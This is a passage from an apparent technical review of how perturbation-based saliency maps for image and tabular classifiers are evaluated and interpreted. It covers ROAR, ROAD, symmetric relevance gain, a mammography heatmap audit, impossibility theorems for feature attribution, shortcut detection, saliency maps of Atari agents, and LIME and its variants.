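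A realistic fill doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map marks the snow, so the deletion test removes it first. An inpainting model then fills the gap with more snow and the classifier's score barely falls, so the correct map gets a bad result.

One proposal is to optimise an image until the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros, then use that image as the fill for removed regions. This fill removed information more effectively than the usual ones while staying closer to the training distribution. But the method requires white-box access and a separate search for each network, and the search may not find the best image.

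### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address the unfamiliarity of altered images by training new networks on them. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works like this:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most important pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
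4. Measure the average accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop is better.

ResNet-50 was 76.7 per cent accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so the remaining pixels held enough information to recognise most of the images. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these.

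Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random rankings in this test, even though they had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained. Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the input did much better than random.

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show what retraining corrects. The data had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and they ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all 12 useless features.

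"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" did not test perturbation methods, and the computation required would be a serious obstacle. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so making a RISE map for each with 8,000 masks would take over 10 billion runs of the network before the first retraining.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a bird classifier relies only on the lake. A faithful map marks the lake, but a new network trained on images without the lake can learn to recognise the bird itself, so accuracy hardly falls and the map scores poorly. ROAR measures how much information about the label the marked pixels contain, which can differ from what the original network uses. Redundant features cause a similar problem. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed, so they recommend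 testing several removal rates.

### Clues in the shape of the removed area

Masks can give clues about the class, as described in the section on fills, and these clues can also distort ROAR. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, which the test then covers with a constant colour. The retrained network can still infer the side from the position of the coloured area, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

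They describe the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information from the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. If the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, the last term is zero and nothing offsets the second. If the fill conceals the mask well, the last two terms nearly cancel.

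Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours plus some noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. With this fill, they found they could skip retraining without changing the results significantly, which cut computation by up to 99 per cent. Rankings also depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first.

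ROAR and ROAD both still favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps without using the network or the image. This blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD.

These numbers alone don't prove that the tests are wrong, since blurring may also remove random errors from a map. Stronger evidence comes from two kinds of random map, neither of which contains any information about the network. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in a standard collection, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71 per cent after removing scattered pixels and 28 per cent after removing rectangles. Because ROAR scores a map as better when accuracy falls further, the random rectangle counts as a much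 better explanation than the scattered pixels.

Occlusion and RISE maps are smooth by construction, so they probably benefit from this bias when the comparison includes fine-grained gradient maps. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's roughness next to its ROAR result. A random map made of equally large patches would also be a fairer baseline than random pixels.

### Symmetric relevance gain

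*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposes symmetric relevance gain, the measure Pihlgren and Främling used for the ratings given in the section on occlusion. It is the area under the curve when the least important parts are removed first minus the area when the most important are removed first, so random rankings average zero. In the bird example, Shapley values get 0.633 − 0.567 = +0.07. Occlusion ranks the parts in the reverse order and gets −0.07, which is worse than chance.

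Blücher and colleagues explain why the combination should depend less on the fill. Let R be the average area for random orders. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a map can beat the random result by at most R when the most important parts go first, and by at most 1 − R when the least important go first. These two limits add up to 1 whatever the fill. A disruptive fill, such as patches from unrelated photographs, makes R small, which leaves a small range for distinguishing good maps from bad ones in the most-important-first test and a large range in the opposite test. A fill that fits the picture well has the opposite effect.

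One experiment used 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four superpixel counts and two versions of ResNet-50. Across these set-ups, removing the most important parts first gave 17 different rankings of the heatmap methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. The symmetric gain gave seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

They then compared methods with 25 superpixels, filling removed parts from the surrounding pixels:

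| Method | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, filled from surrounding pixels | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, filled with the average colour | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 |
| Prediction difference analysis | 0.33 |
| Plain gradients | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.05 |

The map in the top row had an advantage because it used the same fill as the test. But even the worst Shapley version, which filled with the average colour, beat every non-Shapley method, so matching fills can't explain the whole lead.

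Picard and colleagues used 10 fills and 12 methods to test the claim that the symmetric gain removes the dependence on the fill. They found that the rankings still changed about as much as with deletion or insertion alone. They think Blücher and colleagues saw more stable rankings because their tests left out fills that remove information more thoroughly.

The studies also differ in how many methods they compare. With 12 methods, more pairs have similar results and can easily swap places in the ranking. Picard and colleagues also define the curves with logits, which have no fixed range, so the argument that the two limits add up to 1 does not apply. Blücher and colleagues have good evidence that the symmetric gain helps under their conditions, but the choice of fill still matters. A user comparing two maps should repeat the test with several fills and rely only on a difference that persists.

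### Pointing at the lesion

Localisation tests compare a heatmap with a region that a person has outlined. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls on the object. Both this test and Chang and colleagues' comparison with bounding boxes measure faithfulness only if the network uses the object.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examines this problem in an audit of mammography classifiers. Dense breast tissue and many lesions both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide the lesions. If heatmaps are also worse in dense breasts, the patients whose images are hardest to read get the least reliable visual evidence.

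Jaheen used 1,345 views (images from above or from the side) of breasts with cancer from 751 patients. Radiologists had outlined the lesions. Three types of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) learned to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and no network was tested on a patient from its training data. Jaheen made maps with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blurred a 12.5-millimetre window as it moved across the image in 6-millimetre steps.

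A map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 millimetres of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 44 per cent of the lesions in dense breasts and 58 per cent in the others. A large lesion in a small breast is easier to hit by accident, so Jaheen also calculated the chance that a random point in the breast would hit. That chance was 1.2 percentage points higher in dense breasts, so it can't explain why Grad-CAM's hit rate was lower there.

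The other measure, called energy lift, compares the average importance per pixel inside and outside the lesion:

energy lift = log₂(importance per pixel in the lesion / importance per pixel elsewhere in the breast)

A uniform map scores 0 bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. For example, a lesion that covers 1.3 per cent of the breast and receives 2.6 per cent of the total importance has an energy lift of about 1 bit. Jaheen mixed in a small share of a uniform map so that the logarithm stayed finite when the lesion had no importance.

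### Adjusting for different cases

The two groups of patients had different kinds of cancer. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59 per cent of the lesions in dense breasts and 32 per cent in the others. Maps gave them an energy lift 1.81 bits lower than that of masses. Jaheen therefore used regression to compare similar cases, adjusting for lesion type, lesion and breast size, and several other factors. Negative numbers in this table mean worse maps in dense breasts:

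| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, before | Hits per 100 cancers, after | Energy lift in bits, before | Energy lift in bits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

In the main analysis, only occlusion still had a statistically significant gap in energy lift after adjustment. The gap was −0.56 bits, meaning that the ratio was 32 per cent lower in dense breasts. This result is fragile, partly because the adjusted gap was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet but −0.07 for ResNet-50. The main analysis also assumed that lesion type and the other factors affect all three heatmap methods equally, which a statistical test contradicted. Without that assumption, occlusion's gap shrank to −0.24 bits and was no longer significant.

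Adjustment can also remove some of density's effect on the maps. Dense tissue hides some masses, which may be one reason why calcifications make up a larger share of the cancers that radiologists find there. If so, density affects the maps partly through lesion type, and adjusting for lesion type removes that part of the effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't influence, Grad-CAM's gap was −0.51 bits instead of −0.15.

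### A bad map or a network that ignores the lesion

If a map's peak misses the lesion, the map may be wrong, or the network may have relied on something else. Jaheen used four controls to distinguish these possibilities.

The first was a map made without a classifier, which marked small spots that stand out from their surroundings. Its energy lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there are harder to see in the image itself. Occlusion's unadjusted gap was 0.83 bits larger, which means poor visibility explains only part of occlusion's gap.

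Jaheen then replaced the learned weights with random ones. The density gap disappeared for Grad-CAM, and also for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, so it depended on what the networks had learned. Jaheen did not run this control for occlusion.

To test faithfulness, Jaheen used ROAD's interpolation to remove 1 to 20 per cent of the breast pixels and calculated the symmetric relevance gain. The gain was above zero for 94 to 99 per cent of the views, so nearly all the maps ranked pixels better than chance. After adjustment, it did not differ significantly between dense and non-dense breasts.

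The last control measured how much the classifiers relied on the lesion. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, recorded the drop in the score, and subtracted the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This difference was smaller in dense breasts before adjustment and, in an exploratory analysis, after it. The classifiers were also less accurate in dense breasts, where they ranked a random malignant view above a random benign one 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent in other breasts.

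Together, the controls suggest that the maps miss some lesions because the classifiers give those lesions less weight, so a better heatmap method would not fix these cases. However, the reliance test may be less reliable in dense breasts, where filling in a white lesion from its surroundings often replaces it with white tissue. The score may then fall only slightly even if the classifier uses the lesion, so the test would need repeating with a different fill.

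## What can and cannot be concluded from a heatmap

A heatmap that passes the tests in the previous section marks places where altering the input changes the score. People often want to know more, such as which property of a place matters or how the network would respond to a different picture.

### Where and why

In the bird example, occlusion gives the water an importance of 0.20. Suppose one version of the toy classifier recognises water by its blue colour and another by its ripples. A grey square removes both the colour and the ripples, so the two versions produce identical maps. If someone tints the lake green but keeps the ripples, the colour version's score falls to 0.70, while the ripple version's score stays at 0.90.

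A second fill can distinguish the two explanations. Shuffling the lake's pixels removes only the ripples, so it lowers only the ripple version's score. This works because the user already had two explanations in mind and chose an alteration for which they imply different scores. With a real network, the list of possible explanations is open-ended and might include the brightness of the lake, the straight edge of the shore or an object too small to notice.

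A map also gives no information about changes that nobody tried. The effect of hiding a lake, for example, may not predict how a real network would respond to a larger or darker one.

### The impossibility theorems

Importance values, which papers also call attributions, often serve as answers to questions about untried changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. They prove that inferences of this kind can be no more reliable than guessing if the method has two properties:

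- Complete: the importance values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where f(x) is the score of the input and E[f(X)] is the average score over the fills. This is the condition that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the importance of each feature is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

A model with a single feature is enough to see the problem. Let the feature be the brightness of a patch, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The patch in the photograph has a brightness of 0.5, and the fill is black. Completeness then leaves only one possible importance value, f(0.5) − f(0). Here are three models:

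| Brightness | Rising model | Flat model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fill) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (photograph) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Importance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Slightly brightening the patch raises the first model's score, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's, yet the importance is 0.2 in all three. The importance can also change when the scores near the photograph's own brightness do not. If the second model gave black a score of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the importance would drop to zero.

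The general proof builds such models on demand:

1. Choose how the model should respond to small changes in one feature, and choose any importance value for that feature.
2. Build a model that responds in the chosen way near the input and follows straight lines farther away. It ignores all other features.
3. Because the method is complete and linear, the feature's importance equals the score at the input minus the average score over the fills.
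4. Tilt one of the distant lines until that difference equals the chosen importance. The response near the input stays the same.
5. Repeat the construction with a different response near the input and the same importance.

The two finished models behave differently but have the same map. Suppose that one of them ignores the feature and the other doesn't. A user who sees the map and answers "ignores it" with probability q is right with probability q about the first model and 1 − q about the second. In the language of medical tests,

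specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where each term is the worst-case probability of a right answer for one kind of model. A coin toss also reaches 1, without any map.

The theorem requires that the network could, in principle, be one of these constructed models, and that some of the fill values lie outside the range of small changes the user asks about. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the first condition. If the model is known to be linear, the maps give the right answer.

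The limit applies to questions other than the one the method was used to answer. In the brightness example, an importance of 0.2 is the correct measure of the effect of replacing the patch with black.

### Which methods the theorems cover

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. For SHAP, the proof covers the marginal version. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, and gradients do show whether a score responds to a small enough change. It is not yet known when RISE and optimised masks are reliable.

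Plain occlusion is not complete, as the bird example showed, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it, but the same argument still applies. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, so hiding a feature changes only that feature's term. On these models, occlusion gives the same number as any complete and linear method with the same fixed fill, so it can't be used to distinguish the models either.

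A worst-case result does not show whether maps of ordinary trained networks are any better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the importance values predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, so they are weak evidence about a map of 50 superpixels.

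The paper's remedy is to state the question exactly and then query the network on inputs that answer it. In the brightness example, two extra queries, at 0.4 and 0.6, distinguish the three models. A guarantee for all values in between also requires a limit on how steeply the score can change.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels under a watermark and ask whether changing them by 5 per cent can move the score by more than 1 per cent. If the score can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 queries, which would cost $64 at Clarifai's price, are enough to detect such an effect with over 90 per cent probability.

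### Looking for shortcuts

People often make heatmaps to find shortcuts, also called spurious features. These features predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task, like the watermarks in the first section. Researchers can test whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts by planting one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on images of birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. It was 97 per cent accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned to use the background. They compared its heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the background, using structural similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, slightly below plain gradients at 0.62. The maps did highlight the background, but the testers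 knew in advance that the classifier relied on it.

People were less sure what to do with such maps. In the same study, 54 participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't sell it) to 5 (definitely sell it), using one of three kinds of gradient map. With two of the kinds, the median rating was 2 for a classifier that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a sound one. With the third, Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both.

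In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) separated shortcuts that the user suspects from those that the user doesn't. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They then added the shortcut to clean images of other classes. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this switched more than 85 per cent of its predictions to the class where the shortcut had been planted, and as sound if it switched at most 10 per cent. All four heatmap methods in the study used gradients, so the study is only indirect evidence about perturbation maps.

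When the tag was in the picture, the maps marked it. But they also marked it for networks that ignored it. These are the similarities between plain gradient maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

For dogs, maps that wrongly suggested a problem looked more convincing than maps that correctly showed one. For the blurred background, no method worked reliably. Blur is a property of a region, not an object in it, so even a map that correctly marks the background gives a reader little reason to think of blur.

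A user who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one, where the map has no tag to mark. On clean hand X-rays, the maps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, but a user with a single network has no second map to compare. In a second experiment with 200 participants, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. Warning participants about possible shortcuts changed neither median.

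Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with each planted shortcut and 100 without, on pictures of simple shapes. A second classifier then judged from a single Integrated Gradients map whether the network it explained used the shortcut. The classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one data set and almost always on the other, even for images without the shortcut whose maps looked normal to a person. They also criticised the earlier similarity measure, on which a map of pure noise scored 0.965 and an ideal map scored 1.

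That is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces in the maps. It is less useful in practice, because the second classifier learned from dozens of networks known to have that shortcut.

Later methods also depend on comparisons. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up importance over named segments of many photographs. It compares a network trained on biased data with a less biased one. In pictures of people climbing, diving and fishing, the more biased network gave less importance to the person and generally more to rock, water and sea.

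Some shortcuts aren't visible. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) therefore compares how three networks rank the regions of an image: the network under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute itself. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects that summaries over a whole data set can hide shortcuts that change position or occur in only some images.

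*Hide and Seek* (2026) hides whole concepts instead of patches. In networks with more useful planted shortcuts, the real concepts were less important and accuracy on clean images was lower. The correlation between importance and accuracy was 0.85 on portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes. A drop in the importance of the real concepts is a sign that a network has come to rely on something else, but it does not show what.

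For text, *UNMASK* (2026) queries the classifier directly. It collects training examples that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label is the opposite of what the cue suggests. For example, if a classifier treats exclamation marks as a sign of a positive review, it will label negative reviews with exclamation marks "positive" more often than other negative reviews. *UNMASK* then uses edited texts to check only the cues that pass this statistical test.

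All of these experiments involve accidental shortcuts, but a developer can also build a model so that its perturbation explanations conceal what it uses.

### Agents that play video games

Heatmaps of game-playing networks invite longer stories, because the network acts over thousands of frames and a viewer can match the map to its behaviour. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the current frame at a time and measured the effect on the network's choice of action:

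importance = ½ · ‖π(original frames) − π(frames with the blur)‖²

where π is the list of logits for the possible actions. A second map showed the effect on the network's estimate of its future reward.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. Just before such a shot, the map marked the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is fully predictable.

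The map is also consistent with the agent relying on the ball. The agent has a memory, and the blur affected only the current frame. If earlier frames had already revealed the ball's path, blurring the ball once would change little, just as hiding the toy bird's head changes nothing while the body is visible. Altering the ball's path during play would help to determine whether the agent relies on the ball.

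In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents dig a tunnel at one side so the ball can bounce around behind the wall. The reward map lit up at the far left of the wall until the tunnel was finished. Greydanus and colleagues called this a "tunneling mode".

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on heatmaps of game-playing agents. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three interpretations of this kind in versions of the games that let them edit the state of play, such as the position of a brick. They trained their own agents, so the results are evidence about the reasoning from heatmaps to claims, not about the particular networks in the earlier papers.

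If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the region marked on its heatmap should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less important on the left and more important on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The heatmap depended on the tunnel's position, so "aims at tunnels" was too general a description of what the agent had learned.

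The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as important on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the display, made it count down or filled it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by an amount that depended on the change, but the importance of the display stayed much the same. The correlation between the changes in reward and importance ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the display mattered, but it did not predict which alterations would harm the agent's play.

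Measurements over 1,000 frames did not confirm another impression, that enemies became more important as they came closer, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and importance was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five. The Amidar figures come from maps made by masking whole objects, and blurring gave similar results.

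### Faults that maps have exposed

Heatmaps have also helped researchers find real faults. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that played Ms Pac-Man badly, and its heatmap highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts it needed to avoid. This prompted them to check the rewards, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. They do not report retraining the agent with a penalty, so the missing penalty is a likely but unproven cause of the bad play.

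In a more controlled test, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Other agents saw random pixels there. Both groups played equally well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games.

They then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group. After watching the plain videos, 35.5 per cent correctly picked the agent without hints as the more robust player, and this rose to 58.1 per cent once they saw the maps. The students always watched the plain videos first, so some of the gain may come from a second viewing.

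Sorting many heatmaps into groups can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a case where the heatmaps were made by passing the score backwards through the network, and sorting them revealed that a classifier recognised horses by photographers' watermarks. People still had to look at the unusual groups and decide which ones showed faults.

In these cases the telltale feature was visible in the image, and the researchers could check it without relying on the map. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend using visualisations this way, as a source of hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They warn that an attractive visualisation can give a strong feeling of understanding even if it is inaccurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that several incompatible explanations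 can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well, so researchers should test a finding against specific alternatives.

Atrey and colleagues suggest that such hypotheses state what the map marks, what the network has therefore learned, and what it will do as a result. For the toy bird, the hypothesis might be that the map marks the water, so the classifier has learned to recognise open water and will give any bird a higher score on a lake than on land. Pasting the same bird onto ten other lakes and ten fields could prove this wrong, and would take 20 queries, or about six cents at Clarifai's price.

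## Fitting a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for building a local surrogate.

### How LIME works

1. Divide the input into units that a person can read, such as words or superpixels.
2. Draw random masks. For each one, LIME first draws how many units stay visible, then which ones.
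3. Apply each mask, run the network on the altered copy and record the score. For photographs, the fill is grey.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the masks and scores, using at most K units.

LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, L measures how badly g imitates it, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For a decision tree, Ω could be the depth. For a linear formula, it could be the number of weights that aren't zero. The error is

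L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is its mask, a list of ones and zeros. The network receives the altered photograph, but the surrogate receives only the mask. The weight of each copy is

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

In the linear version, Ω is infinite for any formula with more than K units, which rules those formulas out. Trying every set of K units would take too long, so LIME picks the units with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to zero. It then fits the weights of those units again without the penalty.

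With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining a prediction by the image network Inception took about ten minutes. At Clarifai's price, 5,000 queries cost $16.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94 per cent accurate on new posts, but LIME's surrogate gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This suggested a fault, which they confirmed by checking the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

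The choice of units limits what the formula can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of visible and hidden superpixels can explain that prediction, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

### A linear fit to the bird example

With all eight combinations of the toy bird's parts and equal weights, the best linear formula is

0.25 + 0.30·H + 0.30·B + 0.20·W

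The formula predicts a score of 1.05 for the full picture, which is impossible for a probability, and the true score is 0.90. The formula is 0.15 too high when the head and body are both visible or both hidden, and 0.15 too low when only one is visible.

The usual measure of fidelity is R², which compares the surrogate's squared errors with those from always predicting the average score. A perfect fit has an R² of 1, and this surrogate has an R² of 1 − 0.18/0.62 = 0.71. KernelSHAP's formula, which has the same three weights but a constant of 0.10, has an R² of 0.42.

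A linear formula can't represent "head or body". It adds 0.30 for the head whether or not the body is visible, whereas the network adds 0.60 if the body is hidden and nothing if it is visible. If the classifier needed both the head and the body, the best formula would be −0.05 + 0.30·H + 0.30·B + 0.20·W. As with Shapley values, the weights are the same for both rules. The formulas differ only in the constant, which a heatmap doesn't show.

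With the added term −0.60·H·B, the simple model could fit the original rule exactly. But a photograph with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs, and larger groups may matter too.

### Kernel width and sampling

The fit above gives every altered copy the same weight. Suppose instead that the distance D is the square root of the number of hidden parts. The kernel width then changes the explanation:

| Kernel width σ | Head | Body | Water | Prediction for the full picture |
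|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME nearly reproduces the occlusion map, because only the copies with one hidden part keep significant weight in the fit. The water ranks first for any kernel width below about 1.2. Fits with different widths are all valid, but they describe different neighbourhoods of the same photograph, so a LIME explanation should include its kernel width.

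Comparing a narrow fit with a wide one can reveal interactions between parts of the input, as can comparing occlusion with Shapley values. Both fits can use the same samples, so the comparison needs no extra queries to the network.

Random sampling is a separate source of instability. Suppose LIME made only four queries for the toy bird. The head's weight would be 0 if the sample contained the full picture and the three copies with one part hidden, but 0.60 if it contained the fully hidden picture and the three copies with one part visible.

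Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant copies less weight. But this also leaves fewer copies to average over. For a photograph with 50 superpixels and σ = 1, a copy with 25 of them hidden has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, so almost all of the samples would barely affect the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

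How much the noise matters depends on the task. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, repeated LIME with new random samples on eight tabular data sets. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the resulting lists of weights, which is 1 if the weights always keep the same proportions. Linear LIME scored between 0.980 and 0.999. These scores suggest that noise is a small problem for tabular data, but the largest weights dominate cosine similarity, so smaller ones can change order without much effect on the score. The test also did not measure the effect of kernel width.

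Some variants, such as DLIME, replace random sampling with a fixed procedure, so the explanation is the same every time. The fixed sample may still miss something important.

### If-then rules

Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, explains a prediction with a rule such as "if the head is visible, the label is 'bird'". Two numbers describe each rule:

- Precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that keep the original label.
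- Coverage is the share of all inputs in the neighbourhood to which the rule applies.

The search looks for a rule that reaches a required precision, such as 95 per cent, with the highest coverage it can find. Suppose that the toy classifier answers "bird" when its score is above 0.50. Over the eight combinations, the possible rules include:

| Visible parts in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
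| Water | 75% | 50% |
| Head | 100% | 50% |
| Body | 100% | 50% |
| Head and water | 100% | 25% |

Anchors would return either the head or the body. If the classifier needed both, the head alone would have a precision of 50 per cent, so the method would return "head and body". Anchors can therefore distinguish the two rules, which a linear formula cannot.

A single Anchors rule doesn't show that the body would also have been enough, and it omits the water because the water never changes the label. However, Anchors needs only the network's labels.

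### Local trees

A decision tree can represent both the head-or-body alternative and the effect of the water. For the toy bird, it first checks whether the head is visible and, if not, whether the body is. Each of the three resulting branches then checks for the water, so the tree has six outcomes, which reproduce all eight scores exactly.

A tree makes abrupt changes at its thresholds, whereas a network's score may change gradually. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos therefore use a neural decision tree, which is a tree rewritten as a small neural network:

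1. Train an ordinary tree on the weighted copies, as in LIME.
2. Convert it into a network with the same thresholds and outcomes.
3. Replace each yes-or-no split with a smooth curve.
4. Adjust the thresholds and outcomes together to reduce the weighted error.

They explained a network with four hidden layers. These are the results for half of the data sets, with fidelity measured by R² on altered copies:

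| Data set | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: tree | Fidelity: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: tree | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

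The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight data sets, but the linear formula did better on Ames Housing. A more flexible surrogate is therefore not always more accurate, and it makes sense to try the linear one first.

On Digits, the neural tree was the most accurate surrogate and the least stable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation is harmless and may even help find a better explanation. To benefit from it, the user would have to run the method several times and compare the fidelity of the results, because a single run gives only one of several possible explanations.

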